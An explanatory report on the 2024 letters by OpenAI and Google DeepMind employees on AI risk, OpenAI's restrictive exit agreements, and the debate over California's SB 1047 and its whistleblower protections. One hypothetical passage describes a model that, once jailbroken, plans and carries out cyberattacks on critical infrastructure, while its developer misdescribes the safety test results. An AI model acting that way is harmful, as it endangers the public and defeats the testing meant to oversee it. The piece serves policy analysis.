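# Open letters by AI lab employees warning of AI risk: what they claimed, what they knew and how officials and companies responded

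## Who wrote the 2024 letters, and what led to them?

In 2024, current and recent employees of the companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence published three letters warning that future AI systems could do severe harm. They wanted promises or laws that would bind those companies. Eleven of the thirteen people behind the first letter, and both people behind the second, were current or former employees of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

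The first letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (the Right to Warn letter), is dated 4 June 2024. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. The signatories asked "advanced AI companies" in general for four commitments, meant to let staff raise concerns about risk without punishment.

On 22 August 2024 two of the thirteen, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, and to the leaders of both chambers of the state legislature. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) they urged the officials to enact SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety measures from the developers of the most expensive AI models. They also attacked OpenAI for lobbying against it.

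On 9 September 2024, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued a statement supporting the same bill, SB 1047. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) first reported the statement. The legislature had already passed the bill, so the decision was now Newsom's, and he had until 30 September to sign or veto it.

Signing carried some risk, and six of the thirteen June signers stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while employed at one of the companies. In a post that Zvi reproduced in *OpenAI #8*, Nanda said there was nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers. He signed partly to make clear that the appeal was not only about OpenAI. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart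 Russell, endorsed the letter from outside the companies.

Many more current employees signed the September letter. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* cites a San Francisco Standard count of 37 signers who worked at companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Hinton signed this time, as did Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah and the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI.

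### Earlier warnings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Time listed among the signers the chief executives of the three companies then widely seen as leading the field: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. When OpenAI staff wrote about extinction a year later, they were repeating a warning their own chief executive had signed. They disagreed with their managers about whether the companies were acting as if they believed it, and whether anyone below the top could talk about it freely.

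They were also not the first AI workers to publicly criticize an employer. Google employees spoke out in 2021 after the company fired the co-leads of its Ethical AI team, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), published on the day of the Right to Warn letter, describes both episodes as part of a pattern also seen at Meta and Twitter, in which a company hires idealists to build safeguards, loses interest as commercial pressure grows, and breaks up the team after some members complain in public.

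### The terms in dispute

*Frontier AI companies*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are those that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They say openly that they are trying to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), and the letters are hard to understand without knowing that.

Definitions of AGI vary. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), given to a US Senate subcommittee, quotes OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The August 2024 letter uses another OpenAI phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans." The first is about paid work, so in principle one could check it job by job. The second is looser and has no obvious test.

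Two kinds of contract matter as well, and press coverage often ran them together:

- Under a *confidentiality agreement* (also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA), an employee promises not to reveal company information. It makes no difference whether the information flatters the company.
- Under a *non-disparagement agreement*, a person promises not to criticise the company. That covers criticism based entirely on public facts, or on no facts at all.

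Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. The Decoder noted that he therefore could not say everything he knew. He could call the company reckless, but could not necessarily publish the internal facts that had persuaded him of it.

### The departures of spring 2024

The departures followed a failed attempt to remove Altman. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI fired him, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to quit. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board left. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, had sided with the board but then said publicly that he regretted it.

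Sutskever also ran OpenAI's Superalignment team with the researcher Jan Leike. The company had set up the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of its existing computing power, according to *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024). The team's actual share may have been only around 1 to 2%, according to Tech Brew's summary of a later New Yorker investigation.

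Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team, left OpenAI first, in February 2024. Gizmodo could not establish why. He gave his reason in the August letter, where he and Kokotajlo wrote that they had lost trust in OpenAI to develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly.

Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher who joined in 2022, resigned in April. He had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", according to a New York Times passage that Zvi quotes. He recalled that Altman claimed to agree and that little changed. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that he was already thinking of leaving before the board crisis, and that the removal of three safety-minded board members "sort of sealed the deal."

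Sutskever announced on 14 May that he was leaving OpenAI. Leike followed within hours with a post that read, in full, "I resigned." Three days later, he wrote in a series of posts that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into other research.

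Sutskever's public words don't support describing all four as resigning in protest. On leaving, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and he praised its leadership. His farewell may be weak evidence of his views, though, given the agreements departing staff were under pressure to sign.

The four were among a larger group of people who left OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* counted departures from November 2023 onward. By late August 2024, Kokotajlo, a former colleague, estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He told Goldman that he could not speak to everyone's reasons for leaving.

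### OpenAI's exit papers

On 17 May, the day Leike posted his criticism, Vox published a story that explained why so few of the people leaving had said anything. In it, Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing staff. A second Vox story followed on 22 May, drawing on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Together the two stories show how the arrangement worked:

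1. OpenAI paid its staff partly in share-like "units". Once these had *vested*, after a set period, employees regarded them as theirs, much like salary already in the bank. For many they were worth millions of dollars.
2. On leaving, an employee received a separation letter. Anyone with vested units had to sign a release of claims, giving up the right to sue, within 60 days "in order to retain such Units."
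3. The papers also contained confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The person could never criticise OpenAI, for life, and could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. In return they got nothing new, only the equity they had already earned.
4. The real deadline could be much shorter than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review them, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity."
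5. Most people signed. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers.

That last threat mattered because OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their units on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organised and whose participants it chose. Someone excluded from every sale might hold units worth millions on paper and be unable to sell them. OpenAI could exclude people in this way and still truthfully say that it had never taken away anyone's vested equity.

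Secrecy clauses are common in Silicon Valley, but it is uncommon to threaten pay that people have already earned, and an employment lawyer whom Vox consulted called it "egregious and unusual." In Leopold Aschenbrenner's case, by comparison, OpenAI bargained hard but was offering equity he did not yet own. It fired Aschenbrenner, another Superalignment researcher, shortly before his first equity was due to vest. By his own account, which Zvi summarises, the company offered him close to a million dollars of equity if he signed, and he refused.

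Altman wrote on 18 May that he had not known about the provision and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition, and Altman had signed the 2023 incorporation documents that gave OpenAI its broad powers over former employees' units. The signatures don't prove that either man read every clause, but they make it harder to accept that he did not know. The dispute continued after the policy ended. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its rival Anthropic, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about his knowledge of the company's practices, as Fortune (2025) reported.

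OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and within days it began withdrawing the terms. Kokotajlo said he had given up equity worth at least 85% of his family's net worth, The Decoder reported. Both statements can be true, because he left in April with 60 days to sign, so his deadline fell no earlier than the end of May, and Altman promised on 18 May to change the papers. But when Kokotajlo decided to give up the equity, he had no reason to expect the terms to change. He wrote in June that he and his wife had concluded that his freedom to speak was worth more than the money.

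The Right to Warn letter appeared less than three weeks after the first Vox story. Its signers wanted companies to give up non-disparagement agreements for concerns about risk, and OpenAI was by then dropping such agreements from its own exit papers. But in the body of the letter the signers named "broad confidentiality agreements" as the obstacle, and OpenAI had left those in place when it changed its exit terms.

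### SB 1047

The bill that the August and September signers supported was already moving through the California legislature when the June letter came out. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* in February 2024, and the Senate approved it by 32 votes to 1 in May. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to test whether these models could cause or enable a *critical harm*, the bill's term for mass casualties or very costly damage, for example through a biological weapon or an attack on public infrastructure. The bill also protected employees who reported dangerous models to the state, and the June letter may have influenced this part of the bill. The Markup reported that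 an Assembly committee recommended strengthening the protection shortly after the letter and the Vox stories came out. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said she had helped add the protections because industry insiders reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024).

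## What did the June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter ask of AI companies?

The Right to Warn letter asked AI companies for four promises about how they treat employees who raise concerns. It came out while SB 1047 was still before the legislature, but it mentioned no bills. The signers credited AI with great potential benefits, then listed risks including deeper inequality, manipulation and misinformation, and people losing control of autonomous AI systems, which they thought could end in human extinction. They pointed out that companies, governments and other experts had already acknowledged these risks, and did not try to prove them. Most of the letter is about who knows how serious the risks are and whether those people may tell anyone.

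### Who signed it

Seven of the thirteen signers gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had all left OpenAI. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked there. The six anonymous signers were four current and two former OpenAI employees, which brings the total to five current and eight former employees. TechRepublic also listed Anthropic among the employers, but the signers' only connection to it is that Nanda used to work there. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter but are not counted among the thirteen.

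Kokotajlo and Ziegler organised the group. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, approached Kokotajlo after the Vox story on OpenAI's exit papers and represented the group for free, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers. Several of the named signers, including Saunders, Wainwright and Kumar, had worked on AI safety.

Some signers had more recent knowledge than others. Ziegler had left OpenAI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and he said he had not been afraid to speak up internally while there. He worried that companies now had "strong incentives to barrel ahead without adequate caution," according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday. As Zvi noted, the signers were also a small share of everyone who had worked at OpenAI, so we can't infer from the letter how common their views were.

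### The signers' argument

The signers based their requests on the claim that AI companies have important information that outsiders lack about what their systems can and cannot do, how well their safeguards work, and how likely different kinds of harm are.

The signers argued that companies had little reason to share any of this. They said companies had only weak duties to tell governments some of it, and no duty to tell civil society, which would include independent researchers and campaign groups. Companies also had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signers did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would change that. The phrase fits OpenAI, whose non-profit board had tried and failed to remove Altman. AIWI reports that Wainwright said when he left that his faith in the non-profit structure had "significantly waned".

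Hilton gave a more concrete version in a statement that Zvi reproduces. He said AI companies reassure the public mainly by making voluntary commitments, and the public has no good way to find out whether they keep them. His example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for testing its models for severe risks. He thought it was well drafted, but if managers gave the testing teams too little time to do the work properly, the teams might have nobody to complain to except the company itself.

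The signers therefore concluded that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, at least until governments oversaw them effectively. Employees may still be needed in that role after that. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that insiders remain useful even in heavily regulated industries, citing the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets and has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012.

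Employees had signed broad confidentiality agreements, and the signers complained that these let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring the problem. OpenAI's non-disparagement terms had attracted more attention, but Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later founded METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, thought the confidentiality agreements mattered more. In her comments, which Zvi collected, she also said that a lab might become less keen to work with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's former colleagues. These pressures don't depend on a contract, so a company could agree to everything in the letter and some people would still keep quiet.

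Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, disputed this part of the argument, saying that staff at the leading labs had always talked openly about the risks of AGI, with their leaders' support, as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. Both accounts can be true, since employees could warn publicly that AI might cause a catastrophe without being free to describe a confidential test result that had led them to think so.

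Finally, the signers wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them are not yet regulated. Kokotajlo told TIME that the industry had few rules to break, even when companies did potentially dangerous things. In finance, by contrast, US law protects people who report violations and sometimes gives them a share of the fines. Bullock and Arnold likewise write that California's most important existing statute for employees of frontier AI companies protects only reports of lawbreaking.

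Not every lawyer agreed that the gap was so wide. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower attorney, said that about 45 states, California among them, have "public policy exceptions" that can protect a worker who reports a danger to the authorities even if nobody has broken a law. He thought a valid concern about a catastrophe should qualify, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024). If he is right, the signers overstated their case. But he was talking about reports to authorities, and the signers also wanted to be able to tell the public. A person deciding whether to risk a career also needs to know the answer beforehand, and two sets of lawyers gave different answers. (California has since changed its law, and a statute in force since the start of 2026 expressly protects some AI whistleblowers,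 as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes.)

### The four principles

*My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, by Saunders, one of the signers, treats trade secrets and other intellectual property as a subset of a company's confidential information. By these he means knowledge of how the systems work that would let a rival copy them. An internal argument about whether to delay a launch is confidential, but it isn't a trade secret. On his reading, each of the letter's four principles would let employees share a different kind of information.

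| Principle | What an employee could share | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on risk-related criticism | Opinions and public facts | Anyone |
| 2. An anonymous channel | Confidential information related to the concern | The board, regulators and an independent expert organisation |
| 3. A culture of open criticism | Confidential information related to the concern, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | The same bodies, and the public |
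| 4. No retaliation for going public as a last resort | Any confidential information related to the concern | The public, if other processes have failed or no adequate one exists |

Under principle 1, companies would not write or enforce non-disparagement agreements that cover criticism about risk. They would also promise not to punish such criticism by "hindering" any vested economic benefit. This would stop a company from cancelling a critic's shares, and also from letting the critic keep the shares but barring the critic from every sale. Saunders complained that OpenAI had not ruled out the second, and he told TIME that he might lose access to equity worth millions by giving an interview. The principle covers only financial retaliation, so on its own it would not stop a company from firing a critic.

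Principle 2 would require a reporting channel whose anonymity employees could verify. Saunders imagines a company called AICorp where a report goes at the same time to every board member, to a regulator if the matter falls within its remit, and to a technical expert at a government body. His example of a bad process is a phone line to a single board member who can identify the caller and suppress anything embarrassing. He hoped the independent organisation would have enough standing to announce that it had received several worrying reports about a company, without revealing the details.

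An OpenAI employee had recently gone to the board. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he sent it a memo about weak security at the company and received an official warning from human resources for it. When OpenAI later fired him, he says, it told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information. This is his account, though Zvi had seen no denial from OpenAI more than a week after he gave it. Anonymity might not have helped him much, because he had already written the memo under his own name before he took it to the board.

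Principle 3 is the vaguest, since "a culture of open criticism" is hard to measure, but Saunders gives some examples. AICorp would break the principle if it invited staff to post about the progress of its safety work, "warts and all", and then quietly reprimanded anyone who posted something negative. It would also break the principle by firing someone for a critical research paper based only on public information. The principle would not protect an employee who used the invitation to complain about her manager, because the complaint has nothing to do with the risks of the technology.

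*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* doesn't make clear how principles 3 and 4 fit together. If Saunders's reading is right, principle 3 lets an employee immediately publish confidential information that contains no trade secrets, so the requirement in principle 4 to try other channels first would apply only to trade secrets. Yet in his own example for principle 4, the employee waits for the company's answer before she tells a reporter anything. Saunders accepted that the principles were less precise than laws and that anyone putting them into practice would have to work out the details.

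### One dangerous release, with and without a channel

Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical case that fits the fourth principle well. A company trains a new model that beats its competitors, but a routine safety test shows that, with some *jailbreaking* (prompting that gets round a model's safeguards), the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get round, and misdescribes the test results in public. The two lawyers think it highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal.

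Suppose that an engineer at this company knows about the test and that the launch is three weeks away. If the company has set up the channel that the signers wanted, things would go roughly like this:

1. She files an anonymous report, which reaches the board, any relevant regulator and the independent organisation.
2. The company has a fixed time in which to tell her how it will deal with the concern. Saunders uses 30 days in his example.
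3. If the board delays the launch or fixes the safeguards, the matter ends there. The public learns nothing confidential.
4. If she hears nothing, she can go to a reporter. She should reveal as little as she can, for instance that the test found a dangerous capability and that the company's public account is false, but not the prompts that trigger the attacks. The company has promised not to retaliate.

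The model would launch in three weeks, before the 30-day wait ended and she could speak out. The 30 days are only an illustration, but the signers included no exception for emergencies. She could argue that the process had already failed because it was too slow to stop the launch, and the company could reply that she had skipped it.

If the company has no adequate channel, she can skip the first three steps and call the reporter on the first day, because the signers wrote that employees should stay free to report concerns to the public until one exists. She would still be expected to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. A company without a channel therefore gets less warning, which gives it a reason to build one. Zvi read the explanations by Saunders and Ziegler this way, and argued that OpenAI, at least, would probably not set up a working procedure unless it faced consequences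 for failing to.

Her position in June 2024 was much worse, because no company had to honour the letter's requests. Hilton warned that a company could fire and sue an employee who broke confidentiality. Even the federal whistleblower bill that senators introduced in 2025 would not have covered the call to the reporter, because, as Bullock and Arnold note, it protects people who report a danger to government officials or inside the company, but not those who go to the media.

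### Who decides when to publish?

The fourth principle drew the strongest criticism. Achiam agreed that whistleblowers need some protection, but he thought this version would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential material on their own judgement. In posts that Zvi reproduces, he argued that information from inside a leading AI lab can be dangerous even if the person releasing it means well, and that the signers could have asked only for the freedom to discuss risk without disclosing confidential material. He also argued that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they feared the researchers might later go to the press, so the researchers would have less influence over what the company released.

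"Carte blanche" is an exaggeration. The signers limited the principle to information about risk, asked people not to release more than necessary, and accepted that employees should first use an adequate internal process where one exists. But Achiam was right that someone has to apply those limits, and the signers left that mostly to the employee, who decides whether the information concerns a risk, how much of it the public needs, and whether the company's process is good enough. Saunders added that companies should not retaliate against people who go public claiming that the process has failed. A sincere employee could get any of these judgements wrong, and she can't take the information back after releasing it.

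Achiam's narrower alternative also has a serious drawback. The engineer in the example could say that the new model worried her, but she could not mention the test. If the company answered that it had tested the model carefully, outsiders could not tell who was right.

Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic, responded to his point about trust. She wrote that colleagues invited her to launch discussions, knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This is one person's experience of raising objections in meetings, so it doesn't show what would happen to someone who might talk to a reporter afterwards.

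Zvi took a position between the two sides. He didn't think the letter gave employees carte blanche, but he thought the fourth principle would do more harm than good as written, partly because nobody would believe a company's promise not to retaliate. In an extreme case he would rather have employees break the rules and accept the consequences, though he thought it reasonable to ask companies at least not to sue or blackball people who sound the alarm.

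The signers wanted an independent organisation with relevant expertise to receive reports, but they did not give it the role of deciding whether a company's process had failed. Adding that role would have been a modest change, and it might have met much of the objection because the employee would no longer be the only judge of her own case.

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, criticised the signers for being too cautious. He wrote in *The Open Letter* that he had expected a warning about the dangers of AI and found a complaint about paperwork. He thought that if the signers believed the risks were so great, they should speak out and accept the consequences. Kokotajlo had already been willing to give up his equity to keep his freedom to criticise. Hammond's complaint doesn't really apply to Nanda, who had nothing to disclose. Nanda argued that any company trying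 to build AGI has to earn the public's trust, and that a strong right to blow the whistle is a first step.

Juliette Powell, who teaches the ethics of AI at New York University and has studied employee protests, told TechRepublic that she saw little chance of big technology companies agreeing to such terms and then enforcing them. Hilton, one of the signers, had himself complained that outsiders can't check voluntary commitments, yet the letter asked for four more. Outsiders could see whether a company had set up a reporting channel, but they would learn whether it kept its promise not to retaliate only after someone had risked relying on it.

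Saunders had described the principles as the direction both company policies and laws should take. When he testified to the Senate subcommittee in September, he asked Congress for legal protection for whistleblowers and a clear point of contact for insiders with concerns.

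## What did the letters to California officials say about SB 1047?

On 22 August, six days before the California Assembly voted on SB 1047, former OpenAI employees Saunders and Kokotajlo sent a letter responding to OpenAI's opposition to the bill. OpenAI (2024) had written to Wiener, the bill's author, the day before. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that same day, saying that the benefits of the amended version, which an Assembly committee had released the previous week, "likely outweigh its costs." The bill would have regulated both companies.

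Saunders and Kokotajlo addressed their letter to Newsom, state Senate leader Mike McGuire and Assembly speaker Robert Rivas. At least one press report named Wiener as the recipient, perhaps confusing the letter with OpenAI's. Politico had the text first, according to Business Insider. A second copy, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), has the same wording but is dated 23 August.

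Part of the letter lists accusations against OpenAI, including ones about the exit papers and an early release of its GPT-4 model in India. The rest argues for the bill.

### The provisions they defended

Saunders and Kokotajlo picked out the parts of SB 1047 that would have let officials and the public find out what companies were doing. They left out the yearly outside audits, the requirement to be able to shut a model down, and the rules for cloud computing providers.

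The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both chambers, would have required every developer of a covered model to write and publish a *safety and security protocol*. This plan would cover how the company would test whether the model could cause critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. Companies could have redacted only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the attorney general could have requested the full version. Saunders and Kokotajlo saw the redactions as a strength of the bill because they protected legitimate intellectual property. But companies would have decided first what to redact, so how much the public learned would have depended partly on how closely the attorney general checked.

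The bill also barred companies from using employment contracts to stop staff from reporting a danger to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner. An employee needed only reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law." This addressed the Right to Warn signers' complaint that whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity. Bauer-Kahan, who helped add the protections, told The Markup that they should cover more than the known risks of advanced AI, since it might cause harms nobody could yet predict.

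Under SB 1047, the engineer in the earlier example, whose company is about to launch a model that can plan cyberattacks, could have taken the test result to the attorney general on the first day. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop the launch, and could also have published her complaint, or a summary of it, after removing confidential material. An official would therefore have decided what the public learned. Achiam's main objection to the June letter had been that it would leave that decision to employees.

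The bill would not have protected an employee who went to a reporter. Saunders and Kokotajlo presented this as a strength, writing that the bill struck a careful balance by "only protecting disclosures to government officials." Eleven weeks earlier, in June, both men had signed a letter asking companies not to punish employees who went public as a last resort. They didn't explain the change, but the June letter was a request to companies, while the bill needed votes. After the veto, lawyers writing in the National Law Review thought the bill "took notable steps" towards what the June signers wanted. It would also have required an anonymous internal channel for reports, with monthly updates to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, the company would have had to share reports with any officers and directors who weren't implicated in them.

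The last provision Saunders and Kokotajlo defended concerned honesty. They wrote that the bill offered "a possibility for consequences" if a company misled the public and this led to harm or to an imminent threat to public safety. That description is fair and modest, because the bill banned false or misleading statements about a safety plan only if they already violated another state law. The bill added the plan itself, which a company could be caught misrepresenting, and a larger fine. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A company that had spent $200 million on computing would have risked a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, besides any damages.

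### Would federal law do the job?

In the letter he signed for OpenAI, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon mostly argued to Wiener that the matter should be left to the federal government. He wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are national security questions, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. States would spread that expertise more thinly, he argued, if they competed for the same few specialists. He wanted federal policies "rather than a patchwork of state laws."

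In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that the federal efforts OpenAI cited were "woefully inadequate." They wrote that these efforts did not protect whistleblowers and would not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. The efforts Kwon listed mostly support their criticism. He named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. As he described them, one would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, another would have widened access to AI research resources, and the third was meant to strengthen the AI workforce. None sounds like it would have imposed a duty on OpenAI. He also cited companies' voluntary commitments to the White House and President Biden's executive order on AI, which Republicans were promising to reverse if they won the November election, according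 to TIME.

Saunders and Kokotajlo did not really answer the point about expertise. The bill partly addressed it by requiring developers to consider guidance from the AI Safety Institute and by reserving seats on a new state board for specialists in weapons of mass destruction and in cybersecurity. Dario Amodei, who signed Anthropic's letter, agreed with Kwon that these issues might in theory be best handled at the federal level, but he did not accept Kwon's conclusion because he was concerned Congress would not act in time.

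The two whistleblowers quoted Amodei on this and then went further, claiming that members of Congress had "explicitly said" they were unwilling to pass meaningful AI regulation. They cited a Punchbowl News article about Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, who was influential but could not speak for both chambers. Still, their prediction held up over the following year. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, the narrower successor to SB 1047, in September 2025, it still preferred federal rules and saw no consensus in Washington.

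They also pointed out that Congress could override a state law whenever it chose. The bill included a section giving way to federal law wherever the two conflicted, so California could not have blocked a national standard by going first. It could have started the patchwork of state laws that Kwon worried about, and that part of his argument has held up better. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) came from the lead sponsors of three separate state laws.

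### Would companies leave California?

Kwon borrowed this argument from Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress who represents part of Silicon Valley. She had warned of a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California." Kwon added that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Meta similarly told Wiener that the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development and deployment, Nidumolu reported for Reuters.

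Saunders and Kokotajlo called fears of a "mass exodus" contrived. Their best argument was that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever the company had its offices, so moving to Texas would not have exempted a company. The bill's definition of a developer supported this, since it included no condition about location. TIME also reported that the bill would cover every company operating in California, although Tech.co reported that it covered only developers based in the state.

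This answers Lofgren's first worry but not her second. A company could have avoided the law by refusing to release a model to Californians, and the whistleblowers offered no argument against that. Doing so would probably have been expensive, since the company would have given up customers in the country's most populous state.

Their other reason was that OpenAI had "said the same thing" about the European Union's AI Act and then stayed in Europe. They linked to a May 2023 Reuters story about Altman's threat to leave. OpenAI did not carry out that threat, but this doesn't show much about how companies behave under such a law, because the Act had come into force only in August 2024 and its rules for general-purpose models would not apply for another year.

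There is now better evidence on whether regulation would drive AI companies out of California. Fortune (2025) still described many of the major ones as headquartered there when SB 53 became law in September 2025. SB 53 requires less of them than SB 1047 would have, so this is only a partial test, but it's hard to believe that companies that stayed under SB 53's disclosure rules would have left in large numbers over SB 1047's.

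### Would the duties be a burden?

Saunders and Kokotajlo called the bill "extremely light-touch" and argued that AI developers, including OpenAI, had already agreed to most of its requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The main difference, they wrote, was that the bill would require companies to show the public that they were keeping the commitments.

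Kwon, writing for OpenAI, objected to state agencies enforcing rules about weapons and predicted that the bill would slow innovation, but he did not identify any duty that OpenAI would find too expensive or impossible to carry out. According to Reuters, the company also complained that the bill created an uncertain legal environment. It is hard to judge from OpenAI's letter how serious the uncertainty was, because Kwon did not point to an unclear clause.

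In a July letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it stood and asked for a long list of changes. It objected mainly to *pre-harm enforcement*, which would let the state sue a company over the quality of its safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked, so officials might lock companies into bad ones. It wanted each company to write its own plan and share liability if a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe.

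The legislature accepted some of this, and Amodei described the result as about halfway between the original bill and the version Anthropic had proposed:

| Subject | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | Bill as passed |
|---|---|---|
| New regulator | No Frontier Model Division | No division, but some of its powers went to an existing agency, with a new nine-member board |
| Action before any harm | Only over a missing or ignored plan, false statements about it, or an imminent catastrophe | The largest fines required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could seek a court order over any violation |
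| Quality of the safety plan | A factor in deciding whether a company took reasonable care | Included |
| Whistleblowers | Protect reports of false statements or of a company breaking its own plan, and leave out contractors | Protected reports of any breach of the safety duties or of an unreasonable risk, and included contractors |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
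| Identity checks on cloud customers | Remove | Kept |

Amodei still concluded that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours." This considerably strengthens the whistleblowers' case, because Anthropic would have had to comply and had objected strongly to the earlier draft. Saunders and Kokotajlo quoted the sentence without the word "likely." Amodei had also written that Anthropic was not certain the benefits outweighed the costs, and that the remaining burdens would be manageable if state officials were judicious.

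The claim that companies had already agreed to the requirements is mostly right about the safety plan but less accurate about the rest of the bill. According to Anthropic, sixteen companies had promised at Seoul to publish a similar plan, although Amodei noted in August that some still had no such policy and others had been vague about theirs. The bill's yearly outside audits, compliance statement signed by a senior executive, and 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents to the attorney general go well beyond publishing a plan and following it.

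Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell had also called the bill "light-touch" in a letter to Newsom, McGuire and Rivas two weeks earlier. They wrote that no company would need a licence or a government agency's permission to train a model, and that companies would assess their own risks. They also complained that sandwich shops faced more regulation than potentially catastrophic AI systems. "Light-touch" was a fair description compared with the regulation of aviation or medicine, but SB 1047 was a large change from the rules AI companies faced in August 2024.

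Saunders and Kokotajlo praised Anthropic for engaging with the bill and accused OpenAI of offering excuses. They also disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested, but didn't say which. They most likely meant the changes to the whistleblower clause. Anthropic had warned in July that the draft could lead to "spurious" whistleblowing that leaked intellectual property, and in August Amodei was still calling the protections "overly expansive." Anthropic's version would have protected our engineer if she reported that her company had misdescribed its test results. It would not have protected a colleague at another company that honestly followed a weak safety plan and still released a dangerous model. The June signers had described a situation close to this colleague's, so Anthropic, the friendliest of the companies, wanted to narrow the provision that mattered most to them.

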